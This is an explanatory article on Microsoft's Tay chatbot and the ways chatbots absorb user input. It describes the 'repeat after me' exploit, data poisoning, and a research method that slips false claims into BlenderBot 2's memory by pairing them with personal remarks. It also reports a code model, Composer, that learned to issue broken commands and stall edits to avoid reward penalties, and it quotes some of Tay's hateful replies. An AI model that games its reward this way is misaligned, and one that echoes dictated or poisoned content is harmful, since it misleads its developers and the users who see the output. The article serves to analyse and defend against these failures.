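# Microsoft Tay and other chatbots corrupted by their users

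## How a chatbot can learn from the people who use it

Tay was a chatbot, a program that converses in text. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a young American woman. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it about 16 hours after launch.

Several other chatbots, before and after Tay, have drawn on users' messages in later replies. People say they all "learn" from their users, but the word covers quite different mechanisms. One system stores a user's sentence as a row in a database. Another uses it to slightly change the numbers inside a neural network. A third keeps it in the text of a single conversation, only until that conversation ends. The mechanism determines how many people an abusive user can reach, how fast, and what the operator must do to repair the damage.

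### Where a sentence can lodge

Suppose that someone types "Left-handed people are thieves" into a chatbot, hoping that the bot will say it to others.

The simplest way for a chatbot to store what users teach it is in a table of replies. Users of SimSimi, a chat app that dates from 2002, enter a question and the answer the bot should give. SimSimi tells its customers that people have manually taught it every word of its responses. The program searches this database and picks a response at random; it "doesn't learn automatically", as The Next Web (2016) put it. A hostile user could therefore enter "What are left-handed people like?" with an insulting answer. The bot needs no training before it can use that answer, so it can go live as soon as the operator's checks allow. Webwise's *Explained*, a guide for Irish parents, describes the result in schools, where pupils typed their own names into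 the app and read anonymous remarks about themselves. In principle, the operator can easily remove a reply by deleting its row, but usually somebody has to see it and report it first.

A chatbot that searches past conversations can learn from users without giving them a form to teach it. Cleverbot, which went online in 1996 under the name Jabberwacky, saves what users type and reuses it in conversations with other people. *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company that runs Cleverbot, explains the method with an example that starts from an empty database. A user types "hello", and the bot answers "hello" because it has no other line to choose from. The user then types "how are you?", which the program saves as a possible reply to "hello" and can use from then on. With millions of rows, the program still finds the point in its saved conversations that best matches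 the current one and replies with what a user said there.

The hostile sentence would enter such a store because someone typed it, and would surface when a stranger's conversation resembled the original one. In the toy example the delay is one turn. In the real system a line first had to get into the active part of the database, which held 279 million of the some 1.4 billion interactions kept. Existor chose these partly with filters, which largely banned swearing and worked mostly by matching lines against hand-compiled lists of strings. "Left-handed people are thieves" contains no swear word and might well have passed. To remove it, the operator would delete the row or add the string to a list, but other users' paraphrases would be in separate rows and would remain.

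Neural chatbots compute their replies from their weights, which are numbers set by training. Conversations with users can change those weights if the model is trained to imitate what users write. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimates from each message how satisfied the user is. If the estimate is above a threshold, the message becomes a training example of what to say at that point in a conversation. If it is below, the bot asks what it should have said, and later training uses the answer. Conversations can also change the weights through a reward signal, a score that training uses to make some replies more likely and others less. The score then depends on whether users seem pleased with a reply, and the model isn't trained to copy their words.

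The hostile sentence would be one training example among a great many. Hancock and colleagues, for instance, used 60,000 user replies alongside 131,438 examples from conversations between paid workers. A single copy would probably do very little. A campaign that planted thousands of copies (a form of data poisoning) might change the model's answers about left-handed people for every user, including in wordings that nobody ever typed. This happens only after a training run has finished, and by then the sentence can't be deleted from the model like a row from a database. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning off the training setting keeps a Claude user's future chats out of future training, but the old data remain in models already trained. To remove the sentence, a developer has to return to weights from before the damage or train again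 without it.

A chatbot's design can limit this kind of influence. The self-feeding chatbot replied by ranking 127,712 ready-made lines, all from the paid workers' conversations, and returning the best match. A hostile user could therefore have influenced which line it chose, but not added a new one. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) kept to this kind of model for a public role-playing game because they could check the whole list for offensive language in advance.

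A chatbot with persistent memory saves notes from conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* stresses that such notes can improve a model's behaviour without changing the model itself. They can also make its behaviour worse in the same way. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines how this works in BlenderBot 2, a chatbot from Facebook. One component reads each line and either writes a short summary of it or saves nothing. Before each reply, the system ranks the saved notes and passes the top five to the model with the recent dialogue.

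The component that writes the notes was more likely to record a message if it contained a personal remark. Atkins and colleagues fed it 7,178 statements from a collection of rumours and news about COVID-19, and it made a note for 5.27% of them. When they put a remark about a favourite ice cream in front of each statement, the figure rose to 93.22%. These figures include every note, whatever it contained, so the researchers also paired ten personal remarks with fifteen false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, and checked the notes. Of the 150 pairs, 114 produced a note containing the false claim. BlenderBot 2 would therefore probably not record "Left-handed people are thieves" on its own, but probably would if it followed "My favourite ice cream is vanilla".

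A sentence saved in a chatbot's notes could affect the very next conversation, but normally only for the user the notes belong to. A stranger could affect someone else's conversations by briefly borrowing their device, or by sharing a memory with them, as people might with a bot in a household, an office or a customer-service desk. Users can remove the sentence by deleting the note, but they can easily delete the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and advises users to remove both, along with any copies in files or connected apps.

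Finally, the hostile sentence can affect a chatbot through the context, the text that a model reads when it writes a reply. It takes effect at once, but only in that conversation. In the self-feeding chatbot it would hardly have lasted the whole conversation, because the model read only its own previous line and the user's answer. Today's assistants read back much more, so a hostile line can affect their replies until the user starts a new chat.

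On a public platform such as Twitter, anyone can see a bot's bad reply to a single provocateur, and screenshots of it remain after the context is lost. A bot can therefore cause a scandal of any size even if its conversations haven't changed the underlying system.

### Copying and learning

Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to, and Neowin reported that some of the resulting tweets were shockingly hateful. A bot that obeys such a command is copying, because the sentence passes through its context without changing how it responds to the next user. A bot learns from a sentence only if it later reuses the sentence, or something built from it, without being asked.

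This test concerns behaviour, so a chatbot can pass it whichever of the five places holds the sentence. SimSimi's table and Cleverbot's store both pass, although neither involves any change to a model's weights. Persistent memory passes for the people whose conversations draw on it. Reuse in another conversation, preferably with another person, is much better evidence than a line that comes back ten minutes later in the same chat, since the model may simply be reading that line from earlier in the chat.

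A model trained on text from the internet can insult left-handed people without any user having taught it to. To show that a bot learned an insult from its users, an observer therefore needs evidence linking the output to what users put in, such as logs, distinctive wording, or a record of how the bot answered the same question earlier. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting its users and ended by generating offensive conversation of its own. That may be right, but an outside observer can't tell from the order of the tweets whether the later ones came from stored user input, provocation in the same conversation, or Tay's original material.

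### Online learning, batch retraining and the check before release

Online learning changes a system while people are using it, after each interaction or nearly so. Batch retraining collects the interactions first and trains a new version on them later. "Continual learning" covers both, so it is easily misunderstood. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts an asterisk on "continually" in its title to explain that the model would be trained in large batches and "is not updated online". Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, uses "online training" more broadly, for any model that trains continuously or at least frequently.

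A database can easily learn online because it only has to save a row, but neural networks seldom learn this way. Karkala gives two reasons in *Continual Learning & Model Retraining*. Training on one new example at a time risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses what it had learned, and it underuses hardware built to process many examples together. He says most companies that keep updating their models do it in small batches of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples.

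Training in batches can also be fast. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its programming model Composer on its customers' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a new version can go out as often as every five hours, so three such cycles would fit into Tay's time on Twitter. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of words) from user interactions, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights.

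Cursor tests the new weights and releases them only if nothing has become significantly worse. This is a gated update, in which a changed version must pass set checks before it reaches users. Strict online learning can't include this step, because the system is already talking to the public when it changes. The deployment chapter of Google's *Production ML systems* recommends comparing each new version with the previous one to catch a sudden loss of quality, and treats slow degradation as a separate danger. A decline spread over twenty versions may be too small at each step for these comparisons to catch.

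Testing a model before release also catches only the problems that the tests measure. At one stage, Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor's pipeline discarded those examples and so did not penalize the failure. At another stage, it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, until Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. A developer who wants to prevent another Tay has to test specifically for hostile replies, because a benchmark of programming skill would not find them.

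If a bad version is released anyway, the developer can roll back to an earlier one. Google advises anyone who trains a model online to be ready to do this in case a faulty job or corrupted input spoils the model. A rollback works only if someone has kept a snapshot from before the trouble and can tell when the trouble began. Restoring old weights doesn't change the notes in persistent memory or remove the hostile conversations from the collected data, and those conversations will go into the next training run unless someone removes them. Restoring yesterday's copy of a table or searchable store also deletes whatever harmless users have added since.

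### Why developers want users' conversations

Developers could avoid most of this by training only on conversations that they had paid for, but people who are paid to chat do not chat like users. The role-playing game of Shuster and colleagues provides unusually good evidence of this, because its models trained first on paid conversations in a medieval fantasy world and then on what players said in the same world. The more than 13,000 players wrote "ur" 93 times as often as the paid workers and "stab" 8.5 times as often, while the paid workers wrote more about farms and harvests.

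The test measured how often a model picked the real next line of a conversation from twenty candidates. With equal amounts of training data, models trained on players' conversations scored 83.59% and those trained on paid workers' conversations scored 80.63%. Reaching 80.63% cost more than eight times as much with paid data as with players' data. These scores come from tests on the players' own conversations, where the three rounds of training raised accuracy from 81.61% to 87.63%. On conversations between paid workers, the same three rounds raised it only from 87.12% to 87.72%, so most of the benefit came from the match between the training data and the model's use. Players also became slightly more likely to go on to another conversation, by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7.

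Other developers give similar reasons for learning from users. Hancock and colleagues expected conversations after release to outnumber the original training examples by at least a hundred to one, at minimal cost, although the "users" in their own experiments were paid workers too. Cursor found that simulating a programmer's computer was much easier than simulating the programmer. In August 2025, Anthropic asked its consumer customers whether it could train on their chats. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), the company said this would lead to more capable models and stronger safeguards against scams and abuse.

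Learning from users this way assumes that what they type is worth imitating. Shuster and colleagues treated whatever a player typed as a correct answer for the model to imitate, reasoning that a sufficiently engaged human gives good replies even to a bad bot. The assumption held up well in their game, where a classifier screened both sides of the conversation for offensive language. Discarding the conversations with the poorest role-playing made the model slightly worse, though poor acting is different from malice. Existor went further and called the user's side of a Cleverbot conversation nearly 100% reliable, including swearing and nonsense, since a human really said those things too. The user's side is a fair record of how people talk to a chatbot, but a much weaker guide to how the chatbot should reply.

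Microsoft also expected Tay to get "better and better" through increased interaction, according to *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology the company published two days after the launch. The apology describes Twitter as the logical place to find a massive group of users.

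## Tay on Twitter, March 2016

### Sixteen hours online

Tay posted its first tweet, a greeting to the world with a globe emoji, at 8:14 am Eastern time on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* gives that time without a zone, and *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from the Nigerian technology site TechCabal, gives 1:14 pm, which is the same moment in Lagos. Microsoft aimed the bot at Americans aged 18 to 24, who could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", in a passage preserved by the fact-checking site Snopes. One of the developers told BuzzFeed much the same on launch day, as Walker (2016) recalled in the magazine *Reason*.

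Early coverage was friendly. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016), published at 2:46 pm, described a bot that called the scientists who built it its parents and hinted that it liked marijuana. Users of the anonymous message board 4chan had already found Tay. On his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas reconstructed the day from old threads and tweets, and put the first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board, /pol/, at 11:00. He names no time zone, but his times are very probably Pacific, because he stamps his own updates in Pacific time and Know Your Meme lists the first 4chan post at about 2 pm Eastern, which is 11 am Pacific.

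The thread drew 315 replies and more than fifteen screenshots of conversations with Tay. Thomas found people provoking the bot more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked, and he saw no lasting effect on it in those hours. At about 16:50 by his clock (7:50 pm Eastern), when Tay had been online for nearly twelve hours, a Twitter user found by accident that Tay would tweet whatever followed the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that it worked.

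Tay's tweets denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and, in one case, called for genocide. Others insulted Zoë Quinn, a game designer and frequent target of the online harassment campaign known as Gamergate. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports, from a search of the timeline, that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed. Tay posted others without being told to repeat anything, including a reply that credited Hitler with inventing atheism, and it is less clear whether it had learned these from its users. Tay was also inconsistent, calling feminism a cancer in one tweet and writing "i love feminism now" in another.

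Microsoft's staff may have stepped in before the evening was over. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) points to Tay's answers to questions about Gamergate. One early reply seemed to approve of it, but Tay later sent different people almost the same sentence against it. The Post's reporter took the change as a sign that staff had intervened. Thomas attributed the repeated replies to a rule against trolling, part of the filtering that Microsoft said it had built. If so, someone may have written them before launch.

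Accounts of the deletions also differ. Know Your Meme says Microsoft removed racist tweets throughout the day, while The Verge dates the clean-up to Thursday morning. It may have begun on Wednesday and continued overnight, but it wasn't finished by Thursday morning, because the tweet about Hitler and atheism disappeared while the Post's reporter was writing about it. Several news outlets had already copied that tweet.

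Tay signed off at 12:20 am on Thursday 24 March, 16 hours and 6 minutes after its first tweet, with a cheerful message about needing sleep. The time comes from a partial collection of its tweets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The last reply to a user in that collection was at 10:45 pm, so Tay may have stopped answering about an hour and a half before signing off, although missing or deleted tweets could also explain the gap. Microsoft therefore kept the bot running for up to 10 hours after the first 4chan thread, and for between 3 and 4.5 hours after the instructions appeared.

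The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute on average. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) gives about 93,000 for the end of April. Deletions may explain the difference.

### What Microsoft had built

Microsoft disclosed little about how Tay worked. Its website said Tay was built from "relevant public data", which the company had anonymized, cleaned and filtered, and from material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft did not say which public data it used. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) argues that this left outsiders unable to check the training material for bias, but acknowledges that publishing the data might have exposed the people in it.

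The staff's contribution is fairly easy to spot in the surviving tweets. Between 10:30 and 10:38 pm, Tay sent the same line about National Puppy Day to five people. It also sent five people, in about eleven minutes, a stock line saying that it learned more the more humans shared with it. Tay's statements that it was learning are therefore poor evidence of actual learning.

Most retellings omit the second half of the website's promise, that the bot would get smarter "so the experience can be more personalized for you". According to Inverse's *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016), Tay built a simple profile of each user, with a nickname, gender, favourite food, postcode and relationship status, and Microsoft kept anonymized conversations for up to a year to improve the service. Such a profile is persistent memory. Microsoft plainly hoped Tay would also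 improve beyond each user's own conversations, but it never explained how a conversation with one user was supposed to change what Tay wrote to another.

Tay may have stored recorded conversations, searched them for possible answers and ranked the results, much as Cleverbot did. Neff and Nagy describe it this way, but their source is an account of XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot on which Microsoft modelled Tay, so the description is less certain for Tay itself. Their account of the features that users could see is more certain. Tay told jokes, shared horoscopes, played a game called Two Truths and a Lie, and commented on photographs that people sent it. Users also exploited the photograph feature by sending pictures that drew inappropriate comments about Hitler.

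Microsoft had taken precautions. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in the company's apology that his team had built "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. New America adds that Tay had prepared answers on some sensitive political topics, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014.

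Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) nevertheless concluded that Tay had no safeguard against repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", which makers of chatbots usually block. Both accounts can be true. Someone had prepared replies about police killings in America, but a list of topics protects a bot only if it covers the right ones and applies to everything the bot posts. Text that users dictated seems to have bypassed it. The stress tests may have had a similar gap, because Lee described their purpose as making a conversation with Tay "a positive experience". Testing whether a bot is pleasant to friendly users may reveal little about how it responds to hostile ones.

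### The accidental return

In his apology on Friday 25 March, Lee said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay was tweeting again the following Wednesday, 30 March. Meyer (2016) reported the return in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* by 3:59 am Eastern time that day.

This time Tay mostly repeated itself. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling its followers' feeds. Know Your Meme puts the total at 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times the average rate on launch day. The sentence reads like a stock reply to users who send messages too quickly. Meyer describes the bot as talking to itself, so each warning may have triggered the next. Tay also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police.

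Microsoft took Tay down again and said it had been "inadvertently activated" on Twitter during testing, according to The Daily Dot's *Microsoft reactivates Twitter bot 'Tay', and it promptly tweets about smoking weed* (2016). The account was private by 31 March, and Tay never returned.

Microsoft must have had a clean version of Tay on the morning of 23 March, since it built the bot from public data and staff-written lines before any Twitter user had spoken to it. Nobody outside the company knows whether it kept a copy, whether the public had changed anything in the running system that restoring a copy would have undone, or which version the staff were testing a week later. Inverse asked what Tay's upgrade would involve and had received no answer when it published. The bot was still answering private messages on Twitter at that point, and told the reporter that it hoped it wouldn't "get a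 wipe or anything". That was presumably another prepared joke, so it isn't evidence of Microsoft's plans.

Tay's second appearance doesn't settle the matter either. Meyer saw no racism or misogyny in it, as one would expect from a clean copy, but it lasted only a quarter of an hour and Tay spent most of that time repeating one sentence, so the sample is very small. The drug tweet isn't a sign of contamination, because Tay joked about marijuana on its first afternoon, hours before anyone discovered "repeat after me".

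A rollback would have solved only part of the problem. Restoring Tay to its state at 8:14 am on launch day would have restored the command too, and 4chan users already had the instructions for using it. Lee's condition for bringing Tay back was that Microsoft first learn to anticipate malicious users, which called for changes to the design.

### Who was to blame

Microsoft's explanation shifted over two days. In its first statement, on Thursday morning, the company presented the offensive tweets as a by-product of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". That same day, a spokesperson told eWeek that "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills was to blame. On Friday, Lee wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight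 for this specific attack", and that the company took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. Both the Post and the BBC's *Tay* noted that he did not identify the oversight.

Lee said in his defence that nobody can predict every way people will misuse a system without learning from mistakes, and that the challenges of such systems are as much social as technical. He had some grounds for confidence before the launch, since by Microsoft's count about 40 million people were already using XiaoIce.

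According to a later account on the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, the first 4chan post urged readers to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. The hostile intent is hardly in doubt, but the "coordinated attack" involved little coordination if Thomas has the sequence right. In Thomas's account, users provoked Tay aimlessly for almost six hours before one made a lucky find and a public post told everybody else about it. An attack like that needs no plan and very little skill, and any company that puts a bot in front of all of Twitter should expect it.

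Thomas also thought the phrase "critical oversight" misidentified Microsoft's mistake by suggesting that the company had done too little testing against trolls. He guessed that a programmer had written "repeat after me" as a fixed rule, perhaps for the team's use early in development, and that routine quality control should have found and removed it. On that view, Microsoft only needed to list the commands its bot obeyed before letting strangers use them, not predict what 4chan might do. Thomas had no access to Tay's code and admitted that he might be wrong. But even if the command was a deliberate feature, Microsoft could have tested it with a slur.

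Other critics thought that modest precautions would have been enough. One, quoted in Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016), suggested a blacklist of words, or having people moderate Tay by hand for its first few days. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) argues that Tay only had to notice when "someone is messing with you", not understand the world. Its writer, who had taken suggestions from audiences on stage, was surprised that a team that included improvisational comedians hadn't tried this. The designer Caroline Sinders, quoted by Neff and Nagy, said that letting users teach a bot racism was a design flaw in itself, and that releasing a bot on a platform with Twitter's history of harassment was a large oversight.

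Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, was milder. She wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because the state of the art was already higher, but she credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, another maker of Twitter bots, who by her account had told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency.

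*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) makes the fullest case against Microsoft. It defines learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. The code of ordinary software stays fixed after release, and somebody on the team understands it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing, and if it contains a neural network, its developers may be unable to explain what it does or to correct it quickly. They therefore know in advance that it may behave in ways they haven't foreseen. Miller and colleagues conclude that ignorance of a program's future behaviour is no excuse. They had argued in 2008 that such ignorance was itself an ethical lapse.

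Miller and colleagues also fault Microsoft for how it ran Tay while the bot was online. They argue that people should have watched it for at least its first 24 hours and stopped offensive tweets before the public saw them. The attackers would then have had no audience and no way to tell whether they were succeeding. This was realistic, since at 100 tweets a minute and five seconds a tweet, screening would have occupied eight or nine people at a time and slowed replies slightly. Miller and colleagues give Microsoft little credit for withdrawing Tay within a day, because the harm had been done and outsiders can't tell whether the company was reacting to the tweets or to the outcry over them.

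For future learning software they propose four duties:

- Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, ideally with volunteers.
- The law should protect the public, with something like the review boards that vet university experiments on people.
- Developers should be open about what they do not know.
- They should test and filter more than they would for ordinary software, and wait longer before release.

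They offer Candid as a better model. Software in this social media app learned to classify users' posts and held back the most negative. The software could learn about conversation without writing anything in public.

Tay is an awkward example for this argument. If its worst tweets came from a fixed command, a program that learned nothing would have posted them too, and Microsoft could have found the flaw by conventional testing. The demand for human monitoring still holds, because it makes sense for any new bot that posts in public. But the broader claim, that learning software is inherently dangerous and creates special duties, needs an example in which the learning clearly caused the harm.

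Neff and Nagy focused more on how people understood what had happened than on Microsoft's duties. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and looked for recurring themes. Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that millennials, Twitter or humanity in general had spoiled. Others saw Tay as a threat, and brought up the *Terminator* films or suspected Microsoft of a scheme to manipulate people. The study doesn't show how common these views were, because Neff and Nagy don't report how many tweets fell under either theme and their sample left out people who didn't comment on Tay's behaviour.

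They find both views inadequate. The first gives people all the power to act and treats technology as neutral until someone corrupts it, while the second gives the machine too much power. In their own account, "symbiotic agency", users act through a bot, while its design and their beliefs about it shape what they can do with it. They cite XiaoIce, which had run on similar code in China without becoming racist, as evidence that the result must have depended on who used the bot, where, and what they took it for. They therefore criticize Lee for blaming users. His complaint assumes that people should use a technology as its designers intended, but Microsoft had deliberately given Tay a personality and opinions, and people responded to those in ways its designers hadn't planned.

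This is a good description of how the tweets came about, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for them. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) argue in *Tay is you* that responsibility requires agency and rationality, so it can't fall directly on a bot. That leaves the users and the company, and blaming one doesn't clear the other. The people who dictated slurs to Tay are responsible for doing so, but only Microsoft could have removed the command, held the tweets for checking, or switched the bot off at eight in the evening, when the instructions had just been posted on 4chan.

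## How much of Tay's output was learned

Most accounts of Tay say that Twitter users taught the bot to be racist. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported in the week of the launch that hateful remarks "were absorbed into Tay's AI". The BBC read Microsoft's apology as blaming nurture, not nature. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter of a book on language model security, counts Tay among the first examples of a vulnerability specific to such models.

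At least three mechanisms could have produced the tweets. Users may have dictated them with the "repeat after me" command, in which case the words passed through Tay's context and changed nothing else. Tay may have made poor use of text it already had at launch, whether public data or lines written by staff. Or it may have stored or trained on what people wrote to it that day and used it in replies to others. Only the last of these is learning from users. Different tweets may have had different causes, so a clear case of dictation doesn't rule out learning in the rest.

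### Dictation

In *Repeat After Me* (2016), written a few days after the launch, security specialist Davi Ottenheimer argued that Tay's offensive tweets were dictated rather than learned. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted the same words. The user then took a screenshot of only that last post, so that Tay seemed to have written it unprompted. Ottenheimer compares this to recording your own voice, playing it back and accusing the tape recorder. He advises anyone who sees an objectionable tweet to ask for the whole thread.

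He says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the cause was "almost always dictation". He published only a small sample, which by his own account was not random, and he gives no count of offensive tweets or of exceptions. His estimate is therefore an attentive observer's judgement that nobody can check. Elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that *any* objectionable statement began with the command. He also says The Verge reached the same conclusion, but it wrote that "many" of the nastiest tweets were copies and that some of the weirder ones had come out unprompted.

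BuzzFeed's examples support Ottenheimer better than they support BuzzFeed's story about learning. In one, a user tries to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, Tay declines to comment on such issues, and the user then gets the remark with "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News says many of the most glaring cases follow this pattern. Its reporter, Alex Kantrowitz, described the same sequence in NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), saying that people grew frustrated when their questions didn't draw bigoted answers, so they had Tay repeat after them. They would have had little need for the command if Tay had already learned to be a bigot.

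Tay could still have learned from dictation if it kept the dictated text. Russell Thomas, who reconstructed the day from 4chan threads, first wrote that the dictated words entered Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse and remix them, and that further conversation reinforced them. In an update to his post the same day, he said he now thought this was wrong. He had searched for later uses of the dictated text and found none. As far as he could see, Tay repeated the words once, on command, and people then spread them through retweets and screenshots.

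His correction deserves more weight than most commentary on Tay, because he looked for the evidence that his first version needed. But he searched about two days after the launch, when Microsoft had already deleted many tweets, and a slur that Tay reused without prompting would have been among the first deleted. Tay also had little time to reuse dictated text, because only about three hours passed between the discovery of the command and Tay's last surviving reply. If Microsoft retrained Tay in batches, say overnight, nothing dictated that evening could have resurfaced before the shutdown. His search is therefore evidence against rapid learning from dictated text, but it provides little evidence about slower learning.

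### A rule left over from an older chatbot?

Thomas doubted that Tay had learned the command "repeat after me", which seemed to him too much like an order, and not chatty enough, to have come from a system built for conversation. The day after his first post, he followed up a reader's tip with *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), which presented what he took to be proof of the command's origin. The reader remembered similar behaviour from chatroom bots of the late 1990s that used AIML, the language in which the chatbot ALICE's rules are written.

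ALICE replies using rules written in AIML, which Wallace's *History of Alice* describes as a language for "stimulus-response" bots, in which an author specifies the program's answer to a given input. ALICE had more than 40,000 such entries, compared with about 200 in the original ELIZA, the 1960s program it resembles. Thomas found rules for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a GitHub collection derived from a 2001 version of ALICE. He concluded that Microsoft had used ALICE's rules, or a similar library, for part of Tay's behaviour and had failed to remove the repeat rules. If he was right, Tay probably contained other exploitable rules that nobody found.

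Tay's behavior matches ALICE's less well than the title suggests. In the GitHub collection, "repeat after me" produced a request to have a conversation and stop playing word games. In the version of ALICE that Thomas tried online, it produced three dots, and ALICE echoed text only when it followed "repeat this". Tay, as Ottenheimer describes it, responded to "repeat after me" by acknowledging the request and echoing the user's *next* message, whereas ALICE echoed words from the same message. Microsoft could have rewritten the rule or taken it from another collection, but then the only resemblance is that both bots could repeat things. Other bots could too, including SmarterChild, an older one that Ingram mentions.

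Thomas called his conclusion an inference, but *Repeat After Me* wrongly calls it "scientific proof that AI was not compromised". The two men's findings are also not fully independent, since Thomas began from Ottenheimer's lead and Ottenheimer then cited Thomas as confirmation.

Kantrowitz told NPR that Microsoft had deliberately programmed a repeat-after-me game. Whether the command was a game or a forgotten rule, a programmer added it before launch, and Tay did not learn anything when users invoked it.

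An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research in its early stages and to have left over the project's direction. The commenter wrote that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Thomas asked whether it used ALICE's rules, but the only later comment in the thread is one its author deleted. Nobody has verified the claim, though it agrees with the account of XiaoIce on which Neff and Nagy based their description of Tay. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish how much Tay learned, because Cleverbot is also a kind of search engine and it learns from its users. The answer would still depend on what Tay searched and whether anything new was added to that material on 23 March.

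### The replies nobody dictated

Some offensive replies did not come from the command. In the best-known example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The reply came suddenly in a long and fairly banal conversation, according to a Guardian report quoted in *Repeat After Me*.

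IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) cites the Gervais answer as evidence that Tay "internalized" language from trolls and repeated it unprompted. Thomas saw an ordinary failure of a program that builds sentences from a large body of text. He suggested that if Tay had been asked whether Gervais was a Christian, it might have answered in the same form that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. In his view, the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and put them in the wrong place, which didn't require anyone to feed it anything hateful.

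The question had already mentioned Gervais and atheism, so only Tay's reference to Hitler needs explaining. Tay could have learned it from users, who were sending it messages about Hitler all afternoon. The reference could also have come from the public text Tay was originally trained on, since any large collection of such text from before March 2016 would have contained a great deal about Hitler, including arguments over whether he was an atheist.

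Tay's answer about the Holocaust is more disturbing and no easier to trace. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up" with an emoji of clapping hands. New America discusses this exchange alongside Tay's original training data and stresses how little its ability to produce a fitting reply resembled human understanding. The reply doesn't mention the Holocaust, and it would also suit a question about whether the story in a film had really happened. A program that matched questions by their form could have picked it up from such a conversation. Tay could also have taken it from Holocaust deniers, either from text they posted online before its release or from messages they sent it that day.

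Tay's replies about Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic athlete who had come out as a transgender woman in 2015, are slightly more informative. The Verge reported, as did the Italian site Zeus News, that people who tweeted Jenner's former name at Tay got contradictory answers. One called Jenner a hero and a beautiful woman, while another said that she "isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year?" Nobody had asked Tay to repeat either line. The contradiction suggests that Tay was drawing on sentences by different people and had no view of its own. The question mark in the second reply also seems to come from the original writer. The award dated from autumn 2015, so people had been writing such sentences for months before Tay's launch. Older data could therefore explain the reply, though a user could also have sent Tay the same sentence that afternoon.

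Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered its public data, but these three replies could still have come from that data if the filter only blocked forbidden words. None of them, including "It was made up", contains a slur or a swear word.

Another kind of output that users didn't dictate clearly required no learning. Tay could circle a face in a photograph and post a caption over it. Users sent it pictures of Hitler, and it captioned one "swag alert". The caption was presumably a stock line that Tay would have put on anyone, and it became offensive because of the picture the user chose.

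### What the logs would have to show

Microsoft could have distinguished between these explanations using records that an operator would normally keep. For the Gervais answer, it could first have checked the whole conversation, including any deleted messages, to see whether the user had mentioned Hitler earlier and Tay was drawing on that context. It could then have traced the source of the sentence. If Tay searched a store of lines, the matching row should have a date and an origin. A row from before 8:14 am on 23 March would point to old data, and a row containing another user's message from that afternoon would be direct evidence of learning.

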